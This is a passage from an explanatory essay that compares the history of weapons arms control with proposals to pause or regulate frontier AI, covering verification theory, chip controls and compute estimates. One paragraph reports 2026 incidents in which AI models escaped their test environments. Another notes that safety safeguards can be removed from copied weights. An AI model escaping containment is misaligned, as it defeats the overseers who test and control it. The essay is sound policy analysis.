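Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but nuclear plants are fairly isolated from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so inspectors who visit them learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. When negotiators were drafting the inspection rules for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, West German officials worried about industrial espionage but not about exposing wider military weaknesses. Shipyards, by contrast, hold many secrets, but outsiders can recognise a battleship without entering the yard.

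Weapons against satellites had both problems by the late 1970s. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also damage it, so the Soviet Union wanted a ban to include the American Space Shuttle. Satellites had also become important to both countries' economies and armed forces. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the information needed to verify a complete ban could create an unacceptable risk. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989.

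The theory fits most of the 24 kinds of weapons technology its proponents have applied it to, but chemical and biological weapons are harder to fit. Specialised military units handle both, and both have large civilian industries that use similar methods. Yet the theory treats chemical technology as isolated enough for inspections and modern biotechnology as too widely integrated for them. This distinction can explain why the chemical convention has inspectors and the biological one has none, but the reason for classifying the two technologies differently is not obvious. The end of the Cold War may explain at least as much of the difference between the conventions.

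The theories also explain the same success differently. Talks on freezing the number of long-range missiles failed in 1964, while talks on limiting them succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Under the dual-use theory, the later talks succeeded because military missiles had moved into underground silos while civilian space rockets still stood on launch pads, which made the two easier to tell apart. Both changes happened in the same few years and probably reinforced each other.

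A complete ban may be the easiest rule to agree on but the hardest to check. Scharre and Lamberth favour complete bans because everyone can understand a rule of zero. But Coe and Vaynman note that a state limited to a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than one limited to none, because a few hidden bombs would matter much less.

### How much detection is enough

A simple calculation illustrates why valuable weapons need such good monitoring. Suppose a government gains G if it cheats without being caught and loses L if others catch it. The probability of detection is p, and complying brings neither the gain nor the loss. On average, cheating is worth

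(1 − p)G − pL.

Complying is better when this is less than zero, which means that p must be greater than G/(G + L).

Suppose a state gains 10 if it cheats undetected and loses 5 if it is caught. The probability of detection then has to exceed 10/15, or about 0.67, to deter cheating, so inspectors could miss almost a third of violations. If the gain rises to 100, the threshold rises to 100/105, or about 0.95, and inspectors could miss fewer than one violation in 20. These numbers are invented, but for any fixed penalty, the required probability of detection rises with the gain from cheating.

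A larger penalty can make up for weaker inspection, but only if potential cheaters believe it will be imposed. If G is 100 and L rises from 5 to 50, the threshold falls back to 0.67. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington usually avoids serious action on violations to protect the negotiating process. If cheaters expect to lose only 1 when they could gain 10, the threshold rises to 0.91. The response to Syria's chemical attacks partly supports this argument, though the United States carried out air strikes twice.

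The calculation also leaves out fear that the other side will cheat first. Suppose a government that complies would lose 10 if its rival secretly cheated, but would avoid this loss by cheating too. With G at 10 and L at 5, a 30 per cent chance that the rival is cheating raises the threshold from 0.67 to 0.87. If the government thinks the chance is 50 per cent, complying is no longer the better choice even if its own cheating is certain to be detected. Monitoring therefore has to reassure governments that their rivals are complying, as well as deter them from cheating.

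*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) points out that agreements are harder to maintain when many actors have the technology, or when one actor's cheating gives others a reason to cheat.

The formula assumes that a cheater who is caught gets nothing, but inspectors may find a secret programme only after it has produced a weapon. In Coe and Vaynman's fuller model, cheating costs money, takes an uncertain amount of time and may fail. A state that can build a weapon quickly therefore needs closer monitoring than one that would take years. False alarms are also a problem, because a government has less reason to comply if others may punish it anyway.

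### The technologies nobody built

The comparison so far covers well-known attempts at control, which may not be a fair sample. Matthijs Maas, who studies the governance of AI, argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people underestimate how often restraint happens. Weapons that were designed but never built are remembered less than those that were built, such as the hydrogen bomb.

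Maas has collected many possible examples. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive "death dust" without a nuclear explosion. Edward Teller's idea for a bomb with the force of ten billion tons of TNT never got past the planning stage. Governments also abandoned work on nuclear-powered aircraft because of the cost and danger. States undertook or considered roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes, and most ended without a bomb.

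Many abandoned projects may simply have been bad ideas. A nuclear-powered aircraft needed heavy shielding to protect its crew, and ordinary aircraft could do most of the same work. A bomb with the force of ten billion tons of TNT would have been of little use to a country that could already destroy any city with a smaller one. Maas accepts that some projects ended because they looked unworkable, too expensive or unnecessary, and others because of political infighting. He finds only a few in which worries about risk, treaties, reputation or public pressure seem to have been the real reason.

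Some of Maas's examples of delay do not count as restraint in the sense used here, because nobody decided to hold back. Weavers worked for about five thousand years without the flying shuttle because nobody had thought of it. His list also includes the supposed 250-year Japanese ban on firearms. But Maas gives a good reason not to dismiss all the cases as bad technology. After a government abandons a project, people can easily assume it could never have worked, even if those involved thought it could.

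Lists of treaties can overstate how often arms control succeeds. Scharre and Lamberth summarise 44 attempts, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, and call only six outright failures. But the successes include bans on weapons on the moon, on the seabed and in Antarctica, where few governments had much reason to put any. They also count Japan's gun controls as a success, though they acknowledge Japan never outlawed guns. Some violations may also remain secret.

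There is even less evidence on inspections. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts only two major non-nuclear agreements since the Second World War that required verification: the Chemical Weapons Convention and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe that its members have since abandoned. Much of what we know about verification therefore comes from nuclear agreements, and often from relations between Washington and Moscow.

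A rival view is that people will eventually build everything feasible. One version, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, holds that people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology could possibly provide, unless scientific and technological work effectively stops.

No list of unbuilt technologies can disprove the conjecture, because it sets no deadline and its supporters can always reply that somebody will build them later. They can also point out that delays end. In the early 1990s the American defence research agency DARPA closed a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think", and others continued the work. The conjecture seriously challenges permanent bans, but even if it is true, it gives us very little basis for judging whether a halt could last ten years or a hundred.

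### What persuaded decision-makers

Moral appeals have usually failed when they asked rulers to give up something important. The Church's condemnation of the crossbow failed, and so did most of the physicists' appeals against nuclear weapons. Moral appeals have done better when the sacrifice was small. By 1867 the Russian army had developed a bullet that would explode inside a person. In 1868 Russia invited other European powers to ban such bullets, and they agreed to a declaration that did so on the grounds that weapons should not make wounded men suffer needlessly. Armies have since adopted some small explosive ammunition that the declaration technically forbids, but they have generally avoided bullets meant to explode in the body.

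More governments have acted out of self-interest. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) identifies three aims that states pursue in negotiations: disarmament, stability and advantage over a rival. Its account of Nixon's 1972 treaty limiting missile defences shows that one agreement can serve all three, so officials who want very different things can support it. Non-proliferation agreements often appeal to self-interest most directly, since states that already have a technology can protect their lead by agreeing not to export it.

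Saving money can be a strong reason to limit a weapon when an agreement lets every side save. The great powers accepted limits on battleships in 1922 partly to avoid an expensive race to build them. Saving money is a weaker reason when a government expects its rival to build the weapon anyway, as Truman did with the hydrogen bomb.

Visible harm has often led governments to negotiate. Gas casualties in the First World War helped lead to the Geneva Protocol, and landmine victims helped campaigners win the Ottawa Treaty. But governments may remove the visible harm and keep the weapon, as the nuclear powers did when they moved their tests underground after fallout had alarmed the public. Visible harm is also not always necessary, since states banned blinding lasers before the weapons had caused many injuries.

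Leaders' public statements are a poor guide to which argument persuaded them. When Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, he warned that mankind already held too many of the seeds of its own destruction. But his private remark to Safire showed that he was relying on nuclear weapons instead.

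## Does the comparison support a pause on AI or managed adaptation?

Nixon could give up germ weapons because he had nuclear ones. The governments and companies developing frontier AI have no comparable substitute, so they lack the most common reason for past restraint, which was that the technology was not worth much. People who want to restrain AI draw on other parts of the historical record. Some want a treaty to halt it, and others want limits like those on nuclear weapons. Their opponents would rather let development continue and adapt to it.

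### The case for a halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI want governments everywhere to stop the development of more capable AI because they believe a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of their book, lists things that governments already hold back. No private company may enrich uranium without official oversight, however useful the cheap energy would be. The United States strictly regulates new drugs, housing and even hairdressers. Yudkowsky and Soares think it overregulates many of these, and would find it absurd to hold back medicine but not a technology that could kill everyone.

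These examples show that a government can slow an industry inside its own borders, where it has courts and police, although opponents of a pause sometimes talk as if this were impossible. But licensing hairdressers doesn't put the United States at a disadvantage to China, so it can be done without China's cooperation. A halt on AI would also need rivals to stop, and the destruction of chemical weapons is a better precedent for that.

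Under the proposed halt, people could keep using today's chatbots. Yudkowsky and Soares would also allow medical AI if it had proper oversight and didn't become dangerously general. Better verification would let governments permit more. Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest putting kill switches in AI chips and preparing large data centres for rapid shutdown, as engineers do with nuclear reactors. They admit that these measures wouldn't be enough by themselves, because there might be no warning before a disaster.

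### Limits short of a halt

Sebastian Mallaby, a financial journalist and fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, wants something closer to the Non-Proliferation Treaty because he is more worried about criminals, terrorists and rogue states than about China. In the council's podcast *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"*, recorded in June 2026, he argues that parity between the superpowers prevented a nuclear war, so slightly stronger Chinese AI might even be stabilising.

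Mallaby expects a Chinese company to match Anthropic's Mythos before long and to release the weights for anyone to download. When attackers used American models against targets in Mexico, the companies cut off their access, which they could not have done if the attackers had been running downloaded copies. He would relax some American chip controls if China agreed to joint limits on such releases.

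In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, a Hoover Institution paper, Ferguson (2026) also proposes a non-proliferation regime for Mythos-level models as part of a wider détente. He compares the present with 1945–1949, when only the United States had the bomb. China might reasonably fear an American cyberattack and try to strike first, which he thinks it could do by taking control of the Taiwan Strait, and with it TSMC, which makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. He also wants the AI companies to sign a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public.

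The Cold War supports the idea that bitter rivals can cooperate to keep a weapon from everyone else. Mallaby points out that Nikita Khrushchev was not easy to talk to either. But Khrushchev had lost power four years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and by 1968 both superpowers had large arsenals to protect. Ferguson concedes that the Soviet Union would not discuss limits on its weapons until it had caught up. He thinks China should want talks now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable, but Stalin was in the same position in 1946 and chose to build a bomb.

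In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects China to reject any agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. He thinks Washington should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get an agreement that binds both countries. American pressure persuaded South Korea and Taiwan to drop their bomb programmes, but both depended on the United States for their defence, and China does not. Mallaby's deal has a better chance, since China would get something it wants.

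Nuclear arms control is also a weaker model than it once was. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) casts doubt on whether governments can rebuild the treaties of the superpower era now that there are three nuclear "peers". It still finds room for agreements on AI in nuclear forces, perhaps more than for agreements on AI or nuclear weapons alone.

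### The case for managed adaptation

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that the nuclear regime is essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody can get elsewhere. Horowitz and Kahn don't think AI has any such input. They also argue that even one crude nuclear weapon changes a country's position in the world, whereas a better AI model is useful roughly in proportion to how much better it is. They would rather rely on bodies that set standards for widely available technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration.

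The FDA is a surprising model for opponents of strict control, because it keeps a drug off the market until the maker has shown that the drug is safe and works. Mallaby cites it too, as a precedent for requiring government tests of frontier models before their release. Managed adaptation can therefore include firm restrictions on what companies may sell while letting them continue their research.

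In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to change how they work before they gain much from a new tool. Factories took about forty years to reorganise around electric motors. If AI spreads at a similar pace, governments have time to strengthen defences against misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor think keeping AI in a few hands would concentrate power and make society more fragile.

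Electricity shows another way to adapt. Ferguson describes how Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical equipment in the 1890s, got its safety standards into building codes, insurance requirements and shops' buying policies, so that manufacturers had to meet them in practice. This approach works well when accidents are frequent and small. If a bad wire burns down one building, code writers can address the fault in the next edition. The approach offers much less protection if the first serious accident is a catastrophe, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

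### Whether a pause on AI would be a pause on everything

Some opponents of a pause compare pausing AI to pausing electricity in 1880. Electricity was one technology among many, but halting it would have held back most of the others. These opponents expect AI to account for a growing share of economic growth, so a long pause would come to resemble a pause on progress in general.

A halt on training new frontier models would cost less than that at first, because businesses are still learning to use the models they have, and growth could continue for years as they do. The cost would rise with time, so a pause of a year or two is much easier to defend against this objection than a permanent ban.

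AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* replies to the same objection from nuclear history. American and Soviet companies competed to sell nuclear power stations abroad while their governments signed arms control agreements, so competition in a useful technology need not rule out limits on its dangerous uses. Such limits work best when people can tell the useful and dangerous uses apart. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that a country can run power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade, whereas an AI system that helps chemists design drugs might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. The nuclear distinction is a little less clear than they suggest, since enriching uranium for fuel is also lawful. Still, a power station is physically different from a warhead, while the chemist and the terrorist could be using the same AI model.

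Governments held back civilian nuclear power while keeping nuclear weapons, and a pause on AI that stopped companies but exempted armed forces could have a similar result. According to Ferguson, the world has about 12,300 warheads and 436 working power reactors. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity fell from 15.5 per cent in 1996 to 8.6 per cent in 2022, partly because of what he considers overreactions to accidents. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that heavy regulation crippled the American nuclear power industry.

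### Private developers and copied weights

Governments built the first nuclear weapons, but private companies lead in AI. Klyman and Piliero report that firms produced 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments produced two. They conclude that governments have no monopoly on the chips, people and knowledge they would need to control.

But a government does not need a monopoly to regulate a company. Chemical weapons inspectors already visit private factories. Klyman and Piliero themselves recommend the Outer Space Treaty as a model because it makes states responsible for what their companies do in space. Private ownership makes a pause harder mainly by adding investors, lobbyists and trade secrets. It also weakens voluntary pauses because, as Mallaby says, AI progress would continue even if Google closed its AI work tomorrow.

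Model weights are easy to copy, which is a more serious problem. After Klaus Fuchs gave Moscow the design of the plutonium bomb, Soviet engineers still had to produce the plutonium. Someone who steals a model's weights needs only enough chips to run it. Safeguards inside the model are little help because, according to Klyman and Piliero, anyone with the weights can cheaply remove them with a little more training.

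Both sides can use this fact. Supporters of managed adaptation take it to mean that dangerous abilities will spread whatever governments do, so people should prepare their defences. Supporters of a halt reply that nobody can copy a model that does not exist. This is true of future models, but a halt on training would do nothing about the weights already on thousands of computers, so even a complete halt would need some adaptation alongside it.

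### Waiting for an AI Hiroshima

No AI disaster has frightened the public the way Hiroshima did. An essay republished in Russian by Minval says the incidents of 2026, in which models escaped their test environments, were too remote from ordinary life to create lasting political pressure. Mallaby thinks an agreement will come eventually but may need a crisis first. He imagines Washington learning that a Chinese laboratory has a model like Mythos and might publish it, then rushing into talks like those over Cuba in 1962.

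History only partly supports this objection, since some past agreements came without a disaster and some disasters led to no agreement. But the limits on nuclear weapons, which governments did want, came after fallout and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them. An AI pause would probably be easier to agree on after a serious accident, but anyone who expects the first such accident to be impossible to recover from can't plan on waiting for it.

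### Whether the danger falls on the builder

Yudkowsky and Soares think that people who say nobody can stop the AI race misunderstand the incentives. If a superintelligence would kill everyone, including its builders, nobody gains by building it first. AI would then resemble mirror bacteria more than the hydrogen bomb.

A simple calculation shows how far this goes. Suppose that the first country to build a superintelligence gains 10 if all goes well, and its rival loses 10. If it goes badly, which happens with probability q, both lose 1,000. Building it is worth

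10(1 − q) − 1,000q.

If q is one in a thousand, this comes to about 9, and both countries will race. If q is 5 per cent, it is −40.5, so neither would build the system if it had no rival. But a country that holds back while its rival builds loses 59.5 on average, because it shares the danger and also comes second. Holding back is therefore better only if the country thinks its rival's chance of going ahead is below 40.5/59.5, or about 68 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they show that a shared danger makes restraint much easier but not automatic, since each country still needs some reason to believe that the other has stopped.

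The two countries also have to agree roughly on q. The Manhattan Project faced a small version of this problem in 1942, when Edward Teller asked whether an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere and kill everyone, including the builders. Calculations by Hans Bethe and others soon persuaded the builders that it could not, and they carried on. AI researchers have no such calculation, and their estimates of the danger range from almost nothing to near certainty. A reply to Andrea Miotti in the magazine Persuasion argues that AI is much more likely to save people than to destroy them, for example by speeding up vaccine design. A leader who believes this, or who thinks his own engineers are more careful than his rival's, still has a reason to race.

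Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that if a large enough lead in AI would last and prove decisive, the country in front has little reason to accept even an agreement that only gives warning of large training runs. Claims about the enormous power of superintelligence can therefore work against a pause, because they make it attractive to people who think they could control it, even though they frighten people who think nobody could.

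### Chips as the new uranium

Sastry and colleagues, whose 2024 study Hatz summarises, argue that governments can control AI through chips in a way they cannot through data or algorithms. In some ways the supply chain for chips is narrower than uranium's. Several countries mine and enrich uranium, but TSMC makes most of the best chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Daley adds that data centres and their power supplies are visible. Governments could require operators to keep logs, and cryptographic methods might provide proof of how someone had used a chip without revealing the details.

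Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison has clear limits. Chips are not radioactive, so a hidden stock is harder to detect. Chinese companies can also train on chips they don't own. Chris McGuire, who worked on the chip controls in the Biden White House, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working* that DeepSeek could lawfully train its next model entirely on an American company's cloud. That company could cut DeepSeek off, but only if it knew DeepSeek was the customer.

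People disagree about whether the controls have worked. The Wire China's *Sebastian Mallaby on Why the U.S. and China Need to Talk Seriously* (2026) describes an article in which Mallaby called them a failure. In June he estimated that China was only about eight months behind. McGuire answers that Chinese companies complain of a shortage of computing power, and that the shortage will hurt more as training runs grow. Both could be right, because a control can slow a rival without stopping it, as wartime secrecy may have done with the bomb.

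Baker, in a 2023 study that Hatz also covers, thinks governments could make an AI treaty no harder to verify than the nuclear agreements they have already managed, if they concentrated on hardware and prepared the methods and institutions in advance. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* is much more pessimistic, arguing that permitted and forbidden AI research look identical and that AI has no measure comparable to the tonnage negotiators used to limit navies. The number of operations in a training run is the obvious candidate for such a measure. It is rough, but so was tonnage. Between the world wars, Germany designed "pocket battleships" with unusually heavy guns for ships supposedly within a 10,000-ton limit, and it quietly exceeded the limit as well.

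Better verification may also create new objections. Daley argues that improved AI analysis would help inspectors find violations but would also let them infer more secrets from the same records. Each side might then want to show the other less. NIPP (2026) objects that China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat while American courts hold American companies to the rules. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that this fear is reasonable. The fear of cheating is a strong argument against relying on promises, but a weaker one against an agreement that inspectors can check.

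### How long a pause could hold

A rough calculation shows what inspectors would have to find. Suppose that a treaty forbids any training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about the size that outside analysts have estimated for the largest runs of 2025. The companies seldom publish the real figures, and newer runs may be larger. A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can in theory do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers typically achieve around 40 per cent of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴. The number of chips needed is therefore

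5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (8.64 × 10⁶ × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 145,000.

Each chip draws up to 700 watts. Doubling that to cover other equipment and cooling puts the site's total at about 200 megawatts, roughly what 160,000 American homes use on average. At an assumed $30,000 each, the chips alone would cost more than $4 billion. A government would struggle to hide such a site from satellites, and would find it even harder to hide it from its own electricity engineers.

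But developers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less computing power. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the amount needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months, which is close to a threefold saving each year. After three years at that rate, the same result would take one twenty-seventh of the computing power:

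145,000 ÷ 27 ≈ 5,400 chips, using about 7.5 megawatts.

The chips would use as much electricity as a large factory and cost about $160 million, which many companies could afford. Inspectors who had to account for five million chips around the world would miss the violation if they lost track of little more than one in a thousand. The IAEA has the same problem at large plutonium plants.

The rate of improvement is the most uncertain number here. Epoch's range for the halving time was about 5 to 14 months. After three years, a violator would need roughly 24,000 chips at the slow end and 1,000 at the fast end. If inspectors could reliably find any secret site above 10 megawatts, which is a guess, they could catch a run like this for a little under two years at the fast end and about five at the slow end. Spreading the run over a year instead of 100 days would cut the number of chips needed by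 nearly three-quarters. Newer chips also do more work per watt.

A pause might slow this improvement, because it would forbid the large experiments researchers use to test new methods. The past savings also came while spending on AI was rising fast. But if AI systems take over more of the research, methods could improve faster than before. Yudkowsky and Soares want to ban advanced AI research as well as large training runs, which would help if it worked. However, the ban would require policing ideas and small experiments, and Szilard's attempt to do something similar among a few dozen physicists soon broke down.

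A treaty could also lower its limit every year, but the limit would then begin to cover universities and ordinary businesses, giving more people reason to oppose or evade it. Uranium is easier to limit because a chain reaction requires a minimum amount. Even so, enrichment has become easier to hide. The centrifuges that replaced the huge wartime plants at Oak Ridge need a small fraction of the electricity, and Iran put some of its centrifuges inside a mountain.

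On these numbers, controls on chips could sustain a one- or two-year pause quite well and a five-year pause with difficulty. A permanent halt would need another basis, most likely a shared belief that nobody should want to break it. A shorter pause could still help if governments used it to prepare for what came next, as the biologists did in 1974.

### What the nuclear analogy is good for

Critics of the nuclear analogy mostly object that AI and the bomb are too different. Hatz disagrees that the analogy should therefore be rejected. After reviewing 43 studies, she finds that scholars use nuclear history for several purposes that do not require the two technologies to be closely alike.

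The first is to borrow concepts. Hendrycks and colleagues modelled their proposal, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", on mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. A state that tried to dominate through superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage its data centres. This would not require a treaty, but it might not produce much restraint, since Iraq responded to the bombing of its reactor in 1981 by hiding a larger programme.

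Nuclear history also offers warnings. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from the Baruch Plan that rivals won't accept a proposal that locks in one country's lead. Nuclear precedents can also make radical ideas respectable. Emery-Xu and colleagues, for example, have revived the 1946 plan for international control of dangerous work, and propose an "NPT+" that would allow limited spread of advanced AI in return for rules on its use and a share of the benefits.

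This is a fair defence, though Hatz selected studies that set out to draw lessons from nuclear history, so it isn't surprising that they found some. She also notes that Zaidi and Dafoe worry about learning from a single case. The lessons can support opposing policies. Ord's account of Soviet spying suggests that rivals will always be close behind, which supporters of a race can cite as easily as supporters of a treaty.

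Gibbons is more critical, but she also finds something useful in the analogy. Many Americans are uneasy that a president can order a nuclear attack alone. The head of an AI company can similarly decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. The two decisions are not equivalent, because the harm from AI would come later and through other people's misuse. Still, the comparison draws attention to who decides, a question often missing from arguments about chips and treaties. Gibbons wants to give the US government time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, and worries that talk of a new Manhattan Project steers policy the wrong way.

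*Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security centre at Stanford, warns that treating AI like a nuclear attack encourages the kind of all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race more dangerous. Both sides of the debate run this risk. People who expect instant annihilation may reject anything short of a permanent ban, while those who expect a decisive victory may reject any delay.

### What gunpowder adds

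Gunpowder had no chokepoint because workers could find saltpetre almost anywhere. AI does have one today, in chips. But if training methods keep improving, training would need fewer chips, and this chokepoint would weaken a little with each year of a pause. Supporters of a pause who rely on the uranium comparison rarely allow for this.

The history of gunpowder also shows that societies can survive a weapon they failed to stop, but it doesn't show that they can adapt quickly. Engineers needed several decades to design fortresses that could withstand cannon, and states took centuries to bring guns under control. Ferguson notes that Mythos found a security flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years, and that Anthropic expected others to match the model within 6 to 18 months. Defenders would have to find and repair their weaknesses in that time. They can use AI to help, whereas castle builders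 could not use gunpowder that way, but hospitals and power companies often take months to install a repair that is already available.

Guns needed people to fire them, and a badly made cannon could kill its crew but not destroy a kingdom. European rulers could therefore survive their mistakes and learn from them. This is partly why managed adaptation worked with gunpowder, and people who support it for AI have to show that mistakes with AI will also stay small enough to learn from.
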